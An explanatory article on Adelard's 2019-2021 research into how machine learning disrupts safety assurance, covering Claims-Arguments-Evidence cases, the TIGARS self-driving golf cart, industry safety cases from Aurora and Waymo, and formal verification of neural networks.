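# Adelard's analysis of how machine learning and autonomy disrupt safety assurance, 2019 to 2021

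## Assurance cases and the problem machine learning poses for them

Safety assurance is the part of engineering that deals with showing that a system is safe enough to use. For a railway signalling system, this means giving the regulator and the operator good reason to believe that it is safe, which is a separate task from building it and often a slow and costly one. In industries such as nuclear power and defence, engineers set out those reasons in a document called a safety case.

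Between 2019 and 2021 Adelard, a London consultancy specialising in safety assurance, studied how machine learning affects safety cases. Software that uses machine learning gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Adelard worked with City, University of London and partners in Japan, and its main example was an experimental self-driving vehicle. It concluded that the usual ways of justifying safety were inadequate for systems containing machine learning and that assurance would have to change.

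### How engineers justify a critical system

Compliance with a standard is the most familiar route to assurance. A committee of experts writes down how to design, build and test a certain kind of system, the developer follows the document, and an assessor checks the developer's compliance. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, an Adelard paper that predates the work on machine learning, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra observed that this works well in stable fields, where long experience supports the recommended practice. But compliance is only indirect evidence of safety, because it relies on the committee having known what makes such systems fail. In a fast-moving field, the committee may not have had time to find out.

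Operating experience is another source of confidence. If a controller has run for years in a hundred plants, an engineer can estimate its reliability from the fault reports. The estimate applies to another plant only to the extent that conditions there are similar, and only if the product has not changed.

The remaining route is to argue directly about the system's behaviour. The developer states what the system must do and must never do, then shows from tests and analysis of that particular product that it behaves that way. Bishop and colleagues called this the goal-based approach. They drew it as one corner of a triangle, with standards and the search for known vulnerabilities at the other two, and noted that a developer can combine them. They treated field experience as one kind of evidence for claims about behaviour.

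Direct argument lets developers choose their evidence but requires them to explain why it is enough. One weakness is that a case for a single product may have few readers outside the company and its regulator, whereas many specialists read a published standard. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) accept that confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what one already believes, is a natural worry, because the people who write a case set out to support the system.

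Bishop and colleagues define a safety case as a written collection of evidence that makes "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. An assurance case does the same for any stated property, such as security or reliability. The wider term is useful because safety belongs to whole systems, and a component such as a camera is neither safe nor unsafe on its own. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), the collected notes of the TIGARS project, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues therefore ask instead for confidence that a component meets its requirements in a way that leads to the safety of the whole.

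### Claims, arguments and evidence

Adelard writes its cases in a notation called Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives the example "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is the factual material at the bottom of the case, such as a hardware reliability report. An argument explains why the evidence, or lower-level claims called sub-claims, justify the claim above them. A claim asserted without justification is an assumption.

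A side claim justifies the argument step itself. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate it with a case about software testing. Its three sub-claims are that the tests followed a sound procedure, that the means of judging each result was sound, and that the engineers tested the actual software and not some other version. These suggest that the testing was sound but do not guarantee it, since something else might have gone wrong. The side claim is that there are no other threats to sound testing. If that is true, the conclusion follows strictly, but the side claim needs evidence of its own, much as a list of hazards does. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge in their TIGARS notes that authors often leave side claims out of their diagrams to save space. A real case would have to state and defend them, and the missing side claims may be the hardest part.

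The scheme builds on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who distinguished between the grounds for a claim, the "warrant" that justifies the step from grounds to claim, and the "backing" for the warrant. Adelard merged warrant and backing into one element, "argument", in its 1998 safety case manual. The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC 15026-2, sets minimum requirements for their structure and contents. Adelard cited the 2011 edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011). The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), replaced it in November 2022.

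Free-form arguments vary widely in style, and reviewers find them hard to compare. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, responded with five standard argument steps derived from real cases, called CAE blocks: concretion, decomposition, calculation or proof, substitution and evidence incorporation. Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield (2015), in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks*, report that the five blocks could express nearly all the argument steps used in cases from the defence, medical, financial and nuclear sectors. They also set rules for joining the blocks. For example, each claim rests on exactly one argument, and nothing sits below the evidence.

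### The five blocks applied to a braking system

One example is the claim "the braking system is adequately safe" for a small electric vehicle on a private road. The figures below are illustrative.

No test can confirm or refute the claim as it stands, because "adequately safe" has no agreed measure. Concretion replaces the vague words with precise ones. The claim might become that, from 20 km/h with a full load on a dry, level road, the vehicle stops within 6 metres of a command to brake, and fails to do so on fewer than one command in 1,000. The side claim that this is what safety requires of these brakes would need support from an analysis of the site and its hazards. A critic would probably first ask whether the vehicle also has to stop safely in rain.

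Decomposition then partitions the claim. Here there are two halves, stopping distance and reliability, and the case can deal with each separately. In the general form that Netkachova and colleagues give, an object X consists of parts X₁ to Xₙ, and the side claim has to establish that the list of parts is complete and that

P(X₁) and P(X₂) and … and P(Xₙ) together imply P(X),

where P is the property in question. For the two halves of the braking claim this is easy. It is harder when the split runs over components: good brake pads and a good controller do not add up to good brakes if the controller's signal arrives late.

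The claim about stopping distance uses the calculation block, which applies when an engineer can compute or prove a value from other values. The distance is vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes engage and a the deceleration. At 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared give about 5.5 metres, which is within the limit. The claim depends on two sub-claims, that the delay never exceeds 0.3 seconds and that the deceleration never falls below 4 metres per second squared. The side claim is that the formula describes this vehicle.

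Engineers will measure the deceleration of one test vehicle, but the claim covers every vehicle the company delivers. Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object, and its side claim must justify the equivalence, here by showing that the vehicles have the same parts, load and version of the control software. The last block, evidence incorporation, ties a claim directly to a result. The brake test report shows fifty stops with a lowest deceleration of 4.3. If the instruments were accurate and the results were reported honestly, the report supports the claim that the test vehicle achieved at least 4 in every stop.

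The reliability half needs more care, and Bloomfield and Rushby work through a very similar case. Their analyst first links a test report directly to a claim about the probability of failure on demand. They split this link into two steps: evidence incorporation, which establishes a fact from the report, and substitution, which infers reliability from that fact. The substitution needs a side claim that the statistical model is valid and that the analyst has applied it properly. They also make the fact more precise, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures are ignored. The claim becomes that the system met N successive demands without failure, and that there were no other failures. For the brakes, about 3,000 successes in a row would give 95% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000, provided that the trials are independent and resemble the commands the vehicle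 will meet in service.

### What machine learning changes

The braking case works because somebody can say beforehand what the brakes have to do. It also assumes that the command to brake is correct. On a self-driving vehicle, that command may depend on a neural network finding a pedestrian in a camera image. A neural network is a program with a very large number of numerical settings that are adjusted by training. Concretion can't proceed because nobody has defined a pedestrian in terms of pixels precisely enough to check the network against the definition. Decomposition helps little because the individual settings have no requirements of their own. The claim is about images that no one has yet seen, but a test report covers only the images in the test.

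Assurance of complex software often relies on standards. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, published in the IEEE magazine *Computer*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) argue that machine learning lacked validated standards, policies and guidance, so developers could hardly rely on these alone. The TIGARS notes, a few months later, said more bluntly that developers could not rely on standards for components that use machine learning.

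The obvious alternative was to rely on road trials, a strategy the 2019 article calls "drive to safety". Citing earlier work on testing autonomous vehicles, the article describes this strategy as unlikely to succeed by itself, especially once security threats are considered. A driving record shows how the vehicle handled the situations it encountered, but an attacker can create new ones.

The remaining option was to argue directly about behaviour, using compliance, experience and analysis of the product as evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues recommended CAE for this because it is flexible about the kind of evidence that supports a claim, though that flexibility cannot make up for missing evidence. They worked down from the claims that a self-driving vehicle needs and up from what existing techniques can establish, noting the assurance gaps where the two did not meet. An assurance gap is a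 claim that the case needs but that available specifications, methods, evidence or standards cannot yet support. Bloomfield and colleagues were also unsure whether the existing blocks would suffice for machine learning. By the time of the TIGARS notes, they saw the new difficulties as lying more in the reasoning and the evidence than in the structure of the case.

Adelard never defines "disruptive". It first applies the word to machine learning, in the familiar business sense of an innovation that upsets established products and practices, and then concludes that disruptive innovations need "a corresponding disruptive assurance strategy". This inference is weak, because a new technology does not need a new form of assurance if the old kinds of evidence still apply to it. The thesis therefore depends on the particular gaps that Adelard went on to report.

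Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal is also milder than the word "disruptive" suggests. It keeps claims, arguments, evidence and the five blocks. They still see an important, though indirect, role for standards, and a use for older techniques such as static analysis, which checks program code for faults without running it. They concede that people see assurance as a brake on innovation, and their remedy is to start it at the earliest stages of design and make it more rigorous.

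Adelard was not alone in this. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) describes a general trend, wherever technology is novel, towards rules that set the outcome and leave the developer to show how the system achieves it. It cites examples from aviation, space and autonomous vehicles, and earlier ones from the nuclear industry. Adelard has kept to its position, and its web page on the subject, *Autonomy*, repeats the opening argument of the 2019 article almost word for word.

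### The people, the funders and the documents

Adelard offers consultancy, research and training in safety, dependability, security and risk management. It also sells ASCE, a software tool for drawing and maintaining assurance cases, so it has a commercial interest in the approach it recommends. The British cyber security company NCC Group bought the firm on 21 April 2022, according to NCC Group's *Acquisition of Adelard LLP*, and Adelard's *About Us* still describes it as part of the group. In June 2026, NCC Group announced in *Conclusion of the Cyber Strategic Review* that it would remain a listed company and was not in talks about a sale.

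Most of the work came from the TIGARS project, which Adelard led in partnership with City, University of London, Nagoya University, Kanagawa University and the Japanese company Witz. It began with a joint workshop at which the British and Japanese teams looked for assurance gaps in an experimental vehicle. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which the University of York runs with the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, partly funded the project. The sources differ on the other funder. The 2019 article and the notes acknowledge funding from the UK Department for Transport, while Adelard's later web page, *TIGARS*, names the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government security body.

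The article in *Computer* came first, in September 2019. Robin Bloomfield, who held posts at both Adelard and City, wrote it with his Adelard colleagues Heidy Khlaaf, Philippa Ryan Conmy and Gareth Fletcher. It was a summary, with a more detailed public report planned.

That report consists of eight technical notes and an overview dated January 2020. Adelard issued the collection on 28 February. The notes cover assurance cases, resilience and safety requirements, open systems, formal verification and static analysis, simulation and testing, diversity, security, and standards. The project team wrote for both newcomers who knew machine learning but little safety engineering and established manufacturers who knew safety engineering but little machine learning.

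In April 2020 Bloomfield published *Assurance 2.0* with John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California. The paper is about method and applies to critical systems of any kind. It calls for stricter reasoning, more careful weighing of evidence, and a deliberate search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or believe its opposite.

The 2021 templates apply that method. Bloomfield, Fletcher, Khlaaf and Ryan wrote them with Luke Hinde for the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which funded the work. A first version dates from August 2020. Adelard released an interim version for comment, held two workshops with defence staff and with outside experts from the United States and Germany, and completed the 135-page final version on 26 February 2021. The templates cover autonomous systems in general,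 under British regulations and some defence requirements. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against treating the templates as forms to fill in, like a template for a will. They describe them as scaffolding and leave users to work out the argument for their own system.

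## An outline safety argument for a self-driving golf cart

The TIGARS project's experimental vehicle was a modified Yamaha golf cart, intended as a taxi on private property. Bloomfield and colleagues describe two automated functions: obstacle detection and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a vehicle's speed to keep a gap behind whatever is in front.

The cart carried a stereo camera and a LiDAR unit, which measures distance with laser light. A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and software calculates the distance to an object from how far its position shifts between them. The camera images also went to a version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a neural network that finds objects in a picture and labels them by type, such as person or vehicle.

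The control software set the cart's speed based on the type of object and its distance. If a vehicle ahead came too close, the software was meant to lower the target speed until the gap had grown, then raise it again. If the vehicle came within a set safety distance, the cart was meant to brake to a halt. Once YOLO had detected a vehicle, the software relied mainly on the LiDAR for the distance and used the stereo camera's measurement as a check. The LiDAR also covered the camera's blind spot and could override the rest of the system there.

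The developer built all this from off-the-shelf parts and joined them with its own software. The cart was a research vehicle and the developer did not follow any automotive standard, so some of the cart's shortcomings were typical of a prototype. The assurance gaps are more serious because a more mature vehicle would have had them too.

### Working down from claims and up from evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues tried to write a safety case for such a vehicle to find out what it would lack. They started with claims about the whole vehicle and its social setting, then divided these into more specific claims until they reached individual parts such as the neural network.

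They also worked in the other direction, from the available techniques to the claims those techniques could support. They first reviewed the research literature, assessed the cart as it stood, and looked into how their industrial partners developed vehicles and what those partners expected to use the cart for within about two years.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check software. Researchers had methods for proving that a network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a given image. But such a proof doesn't show that the network can find people on a real road, which is what the safety case needs to claim.

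The project listed its gaps in a table, with a planned response to each. One gap was how far diversity (using differently built components for the same function) could reduce a vehicle's reliance on a machine-learning component. The team planned to evaluate probabilistic models and try out diverse designs.

Working from both ends helps a company avoid collecting test results without knowing which claim they support, or drawing a diagram of claims with no evidence beneath them. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, has since made the same point in a conference paper: "evidence without a claim is simply trivia". The method's weakness is that it finds gaps only beneath claims that somebody thought to write, so a hazard that the writers overlooked does not appear as a gap.

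### From the top claim to the camera

The outline case appears in the first of the TIGARS notes. Bloomfield and colleagues had described it in their 2019 article as a case for the experimental vehicle. In the notes, they present it as a template for autonomous vehicles in general and illustrate it with an architecture from an industry report, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, instead of the cart's own. The cart supplied experience and examples, but nobody could have used the outline as a safety case for putting the cart into service.

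The top-level claim is that the system meets its key properties. The rest of the case covers how much trust the system needs, whether it deserves that trust when first deployed, and whether it will continue to deserve it.

The trust needed depends on what "system" and "key properties" mean. The system might be one cart or a whole taxi service. The properties might come from published ethical principles, such as those of the European Union's expert group on AI, but specialists had not agreed on what a word like "fair" means for a vehicle that uses machine learning. The intended use also matters, because a slow vehicle on a closed site needs different functions and a different level of performance from one that drives itself on motorways.

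The case also needs claims about the developer's competence, commitment and resources. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that such claims cannot settle whether a vehicle is trustworthy, but they would worry if a case lacked them. They say that a case also needs a claim about suppliers, but they leave that subject outside the project, which is a considerable omission for a vehicle made largely from bought-in parts.

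Trust over time depends on three further claims: that somebody notices when the system needs to change, that engineers make the change, and that the change is adequate. The project explored these claims mainly through a parcel delivery service.

It is the question of initial trust that leads down to the neural network. In simplified form, the thread runs as follows:

1. The system is trustworthy enough to deploy.
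2. Its components, working together, produce the behaviour that the top claim needs.
3. The vision component plays its part. Somebody has defined its required behaviour correctly, it behaves that way when deployed, and it will continue to do so.
4. The algorithm (here, the trained network) and the platform that runs it each have the necessary attributes, such as timing and reliability.
5. Tests, static analysis and formal verification support the claims about those attributes.

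The case therefore splits the vehicle into components before it considers their attributes. It could instead start with the attributes, with one branch for safety, another for reliability and so on, each divided into components. Bloomfield and colleagues give two reasons for caution about that order. Safety is a property of the whole system, so it does not apply to a single camera in the same way. Also, some claims about a component do not come from the vehicle's high-level requirements. For example, the case may need to establish where the camera's software came from because another part of the argument deals with suppliers.

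How well YOLO has to perform depends on the rest of the cart. Failing to recognise a pedestrian is less dangerous if a LiDAR can stop the cart for anything in its path than if braking depends on the label YOLO assigns. Nobody can set a sensible target for YOLO before knowing which arrangement the cart uses.

The drawback of splitting by component is that some attributes, such as the total delay before the cart brakes, involve several components. Bloomfield and colleagues do not insist on the order, and with either one the case needs trustworthy evidence at its lowest level.

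The argument lacks support at this point because, as Bloomfield and colleagues concluded, even the best methods for verifying and testing machine learning were not mature enough to support claims about how a component behaves. A developer can rely less on the network by adding a safety monitor, a simpler component that watches the network and triggers a safe response. The outline includes claims for such a monitor, but the monitor also needs sensors, and someone has to show that those work.

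### Building before the use is known

One gap in the argument comes long before the part about the network, because the trust a vehicle needs depends on its use, and developers of new technology often start building before they have decided what the vehicle is for. In what Bloomfield and colleagues call the innovation lifecycle, a company starts with a platform for trying out technologies and turns it into a product in stages. It may first focus on making the functions work, and add assurance and security later.

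Some invented figures show why this is a problem. Suppose the cart fails dangerously once in 100,000 trips. A single cart making 20 trips a day would have such a failure about once in 14 years, while five hundred carts used at the same rate would have one every ten days. The failure rate per trip is the same, but an engineer testing the prototype cannot decide whether it is good enough without knowing whether the company plans to run one cart or five hundred.

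Scale also brings new kinds of risk. If a town came to depend on the carts for its transport, a fault or an attack that stopped all of them at once would be serious, even if every cart stopped safely. A trial with one vehicle on private land would not reveal this risk. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the early trials need to account for the more demanding requirements that will apply later, which is possible only if the developer has set out its plans.

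Bloomfield and colleagues warn that discovering requirements during development, as software teams often do, might lead to designs that do not scale and, in the extreme, to ones that could never go into service. For instance, a company might choose its sensors and computers for a quiet private road and learn years later that public streets require a second, independent set that the design has no room for.

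Their own advice is less strict than this objection suggests. They accept that companies will need to develop requirements progressively. They recommend that a company define its innovation cycle explicitly and consider safety and security together at every stage. If most of the requirements are missing at the start, they say it should assess whether it can feasibly add them later, given that the architecture will have to change and the evidence will have to grow. The advice is reasonable, but it doesn't include a way to make that assessment while the eventual use is still unknown.

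There is fairly little evidence that the problem is widespread. Bloomfield and colleagues say they believe the lifecycle is typical of many companies in the industry, but they had looked closely at one vehicle and at their own partners' processes. The cart was not an extreme case, since it had an intended use, but "a taxi on private property" alone does not specify how many carts there will be, how fast they will go or who else will be on the road.

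Researchers were still working on the problem several years later. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adds a safety-argument layer to a process for designing automated driving functions, so that engineers develop the argument during design rather than afterwards. The paper reports finding little published work on how to do this.

### What the outline leaves unfinished

Bloomfield and colleagues call building a full assurance case for an autonomous vehicle an open problem. The outline argument leaves out most of the side claims, including the one for the split into components. On the cart, that side claim would have to cover late signals, disagreements between the LiDAR and the camera, and objects that neither detects. Without it, the argument assumes that these problems are handled.

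Many of the lowest-level claims in the outline also have no support. Bloomfield and colleagues say that these claims need expansion and further research, and they expect the parts that use machine learning to be particularly hard. The outline therefore shows which claims a case would need, but gives much less information about how difficult each one is to support. The project relied on its separate technical studies for that.

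The outline also leaves open whether the five CAE blocks are sufficient. In the 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues thought that a case might need new ones, for example to argue from experimental data about how much each of several diverse subsystems contributes to safety. In the notes they used only the ordinary blocks. These worked well enough for the upper part of the outline, which resembles the case for any complex machine. But the claims about machine learning, which are the most likely to need a new kind of step, are also the ones that most need expansion. Bloomfield and colleagues may have been right to stop worrying about the blocks, but they had not yet tested them on the difficult parts of a case.

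### Safety cases from vehicle operators

Other organisations were already writing safety cases for public roads. TRL's *StreetWise* (2019) publicly summarises a case that TRL, a British transport consultancy, wrote for the developer FiveAI's trials in south London. The intended use is much clearer than the golf cart's. Ford Mondeos drove a fixed route of about 7 miles between Croydon and Bromley, where the speed limit never exceeds 30 mph. But the case did not have to place much trust in machine learning, because every car had a trained driver ready to take over, whom TRL describes as the primary safeguard. The summary includes neither a structure of claims nor the underlying evidence.

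A driverless service cannot rely on such a safeguard. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains how the company prepared to remove the drivers from its trucks. Aurora first chooses the area where it wants to operate, then defines the "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that the system must handle. Its first driverless safety case covered a route between Dallas and Houston, and the limits at launch included sustained winds of 25 mph and gusts of 35 mph. Aurora keeps separate cases for trucks with a human operator on board. Those include claims about the operator's training, which do not apply to driverless trucks.

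Aurora's fallback also differs from the one in the TIGARS notes. Bloomfield and colleagues associate the "minimum risk condition" with the point at which a vehicle must switch to manual control. Nobody on a driverless truck can take control, so Aurora uses nearly the same term for a state the truck reaches by itself, such as being parked away from traffic.

Aurora is to some extent discovering requirements as it goes, because it adds routes and capabilities over time. But each step has a stated use, and the company's process requires it to keep the safety case complete as it expands. A design that suits motorways may still turn out to be wrong for city streets, as Bloomfield and colleagues feared, but this process should let the company find that out before it launches there.

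Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the United States, links trust to use even more directly. Its safety case covers the whole service, including dispatching, roadside help and remote assistance (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo uses to decide whether a new release is ready. The assessment is for a particular vehicle configuration, set of operating conditions, location and size of deployment. In testimony to the US Senate in 2026, Waymo likewise spoke of readiness at "a given mileage scale". Adelard wanted developers to make this kind of link between scale and trust at the prototype stage.

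The 2025 paper does not give the targets. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks after discussing more precisely what to measure, and they refer readers to other publications for how Waymo sets some of its own. An outsider can see that Waymo has considered how much trust its service needs, but cannot fully check its conclusion.

Much of Waymo's evidence concerns the behaviour of the driving system as a whole. To assess collision avoidance, for example, the company tests the system in conflicts that other road users cause and compares the outcomes with a benchmark, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. The comparison depends on whether a collision happens and how severe it is, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. This partly avoids the obstacle that stopped Adelard's thread, but the results still cover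 only the tested scenarios, and good overall behaviour does not establish that the vision component meets its own requirement. Favarò and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can yet combine the risks from every source into one overall figure.

Waymo's safety case also serves a different purpose from Adelard's outline. Waymo approves each release under what it calls its safety framework, a set of principles, methods and rules for making decisions. The safety case explains that framework and assesses whether it is sound and whether staff apply it properly. It supports the claim that a release is safe by examining the process used to approve it, whereas Adelard's outline is mainly an argument about the vehicle and its parts.

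Operators also have far more operating experience than the TIGARS team could draw on. Waymo reports more than 270 million miles of fully autonomous driving through June 2026. Favarò and colleagues use results from the road to confirm Waymo's predictions from before deployment. The usual limits of operating experience still apply when Waymo changes its software or enters a new city.

Outsiders can read only part of these cases. Aurora (2024) said its case contained 460 claims in total. It has published the top four levels of its general framework, which starts from the claim that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support this one, covering normal driving, faults, correcting safety problems, misuse and unavoidable events, and the company's trustworthiness. Favarò and colleagues describe their 2023 report as "a methods paper, not a results paper". Motional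 (2026), another developer of driverless cars, lists road tests, closed-course tests and simulation among the evidence behind its decisions.

Aurora's finished safety cases can include known risks that the company has decided to accept. Aurora closes a claim when the requirement behind it passes its tests. If a requirement fails, the company may fix the problem or reduce the risk, or its Safety Review Board, a group of senior managers, may accept the risk. Aurora says it has closed safety cases for several releases that drive with no human behind the wheel.

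Independent audits help somewhat. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited the way it manages its safety case and found that it satisfied ISO 15026-2 and followed industry guidance. The audit checked the process through documents and interviews, and did not reassess whether the vehicles are safe. Edge Case (2026), a safety consultancy, spent three months on Aurora's case and judged it well structured and actively maintained. It reviewed the whole structure but only a sample of the claims, and its announcement does not give the sample size. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, though the consultancy says he has no role in selecting projects or influencing reports.

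Even less public detail is available about the vision component. Aurora describes how specialists label objects in recorded footage, such as debris in the truck's lane, and how engineers then test whether new versions of the perception software find them. It gives neither a pass mark nor results for these tests. Even with both, somebody would still have to argue that performance on the labelled recordings carries over to whatever the truck meets on its next journey.

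## Formal verification of neural networks and the missing specifications

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input in a range, so formal verification is attractive for a component such as the golf cart's neural network. In the fourth TIGARS note, Bloomfield and colleagues examined whether such proofs could support the lowest-level claims in their outline case.

A proof needs a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. For a network f, the specification gives a set of inputs and a property, and the engineer tries to show that f(x) has the property for every x in the set. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), verification programs in practice search for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output lacks the property. If a complete search finds none, the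 property holds.

An engineer can check conventional software by comparing its code with the requirement. This is of little help with a neural network, because the code is mostly multiplication and addition and would look much the same in a network trained for a different task. The network's behaviour depends on numerical settings learned in training. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that the design of such a system determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Anyone who wants to prove something about the network has to specify what those settings should achieve and then reason about them.

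### Pointwise robustness

Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the research and found only one specification written with machine learning in mind, which they call pointwise robustness and most researchers call local robustness. It is a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer.

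A classifier f is robust at an input x, for a distance η, if

f(y) = f(x) for every input y with d(x, y) ≤ η,

where d is some measure of the distance between two inputs. One choice is ordinary Euclidean distance. Another is the largest change in any single coordinate, so that for an image, η limits how much brighter or darker each pixel may become.

Consider a classifier with two inputs that outputs "yes" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 > 0. At the point (2, 1) the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so the output is "yes". The score falls fastest in the direction (−3, −4), at a rate of √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of distance. It therefore first reaches zero at a Euclidean distance of 1, at (1.4, 0.2), and the output stays "yes" at every smaller distance. If each coordinate can instead change separately by up to η, the score falls most when both decrease by η, a drop of 3η + 4η = 7η. The output then stays "yes" as long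 as η is below 5/7, or about 0.71.

The second calculation also helps explain adversarial examples. The score falls by η times the sum of the weights, which is only 7 here. An image has thousands of inputs, so changes that are invisible in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the score.

The same kind of proof for the golf cart's network could show that, for one photograph of a pedestrian, no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel removes the label "person". At 20 km/h the cart travels more than half a metre in a tenth of a second. By then many pixels will have changed by far more than two levels, so the proof would not cover the new image. It also would not cover other pedestrians, dusk or rain.

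The proof also does not show that the label is correct, because robustness only requires the label to stay the same. For example, a network that labelled every image "empty road" would be robust.

### Three early methods

Even this limited property is hard to prove. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we fix which ReLUs output zero, the network reduces to linear formulas like the one above, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ such combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so any known method may take impractically long in the worst case.

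Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed three methods. The earliest was Pulina and Tacchella's, published in 2010 in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They replaced the network's curved functions with looser linear constraints, chosen so that anything they proved about the approximation also held for the real network. If they found a counterexample that applied only to the approximation, they tightened the approximation and tried again. The network in their case study had a single hidden layer with fewer than a dozen neurons.

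In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues divided the neighbourhood of an image into a finite set of points and searched all of them, working through the network layer by layer. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a case study of the method on a network with six layers and hundreds of neurons. This seems to understate the size of network the method can handle, since *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that it scales to VGG16, a large image classifier.

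However, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the guarantee assumes only some of the neurons matter for each input, so an attacker could exploit a neuron that the analysis ignored. Katz and colleagues add that the guarantee also depends on the chosen points properly representing the infinitely many points between them.

Their own program, Reluplex, avoids that second assumption. It extends a standard algorithm for linear problems by letting ReLUs temporarily have inconsistent values during the search, and it considers the "on" and "off" cases separately only when necessary. Katz and colleagues applied it to networks with 300 ReLUs each. Bloomfield and colleagues considered it less scalable than Huang's method but more promising, because it could check requirements about a network's purpose as well as its robustness.

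### Why ACAS Xu could be specified

The networks belonged to a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system tells an aircraft that it is clear of conflict or that it should turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). Its developers had used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified avionics hardware. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

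Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading and the two speeds. Engineers can therefore state a requirement in ordinary terms, for example, that the network must advise a strong right turn if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They turn "near" and "from the left" into ranges for the inputs, and the verifier searches those ranges. The table is also a reference for what the networks should do.

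Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved that the advice from 42 networks is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks in a total of about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

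One of the ten requirements turned out to be wrong. It said that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. So even with five meaningful inputs and a table to compare against, the engineers had not fully settled what they wanted. The proofs also did not show that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, which Katz and colleagues left for later work.

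Pedestrian detection is much harder to specify. The brightness of one pixel means nothing on its own, and a requirement to detect any person in the cart's path would have to cover every image of such a person, whatever their clothes and posture and however much of them a parked car hides. Nobody knows how to write that as limits on pixel values. There is also no older program to use as a reference, since developers use machine learning for this task largely because they cannot write the rules by hand.

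Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that vision systems may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for vehicle safety. They were more hopeful about planning components, which work from quantities such as distance and speed. They recommended that researchers develop new specifications that support particular claims in an assurance case. They also wanted machine-learning and verification researchers to design networks that are easier to verify, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) had proposed.

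### Is robustness useful as safety evidence?

Since nobody could specify pedestrian detection, researchers proved robustness instead. Bloomfield and colleagues could not see which claim about the safety of an autonomous system such proofs would support, and they did not regard research into them as a priority for critical real-time systems.

The best reply from verification researchers is that there may be no alternative to checking local robustness. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) say that specifying what a network should do is often impractical, if not impossible, when its inputs are images or text, whereas local robustness remains well defined. Katz and colleagues consider robustness a safety matter in itself, and note that developers can use adversarial examples to train a more robust network.

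Robustness can also support at least one kind of claim. An engineer might measure the noise in the golf cart's camera and then prove that noise of that size does not change the label on any of 500 recorded images of pedestrians. This would belong in a safety case, though far below the claim that the cart detects pedestrians. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore went a little too far in dismissing robustness altogether, but they had good reasons for giving it a low priority.

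One reason was that researchers chose their neighbourhoods arbitrarily and usually made them very small. The arbitrariness is partly a fault of practice, since an engineer can base η on the camera's measured noise. But many of the changes that matter on a road, such as a pedestrian turning round or walking into shadow, are much larger than noise. Huang and colleagues tried to address this by considering scratches and changes of camera angle or lighting that would not alter a person's judgement of the image, but somebody still has to decide which changes to include and how large they may be.

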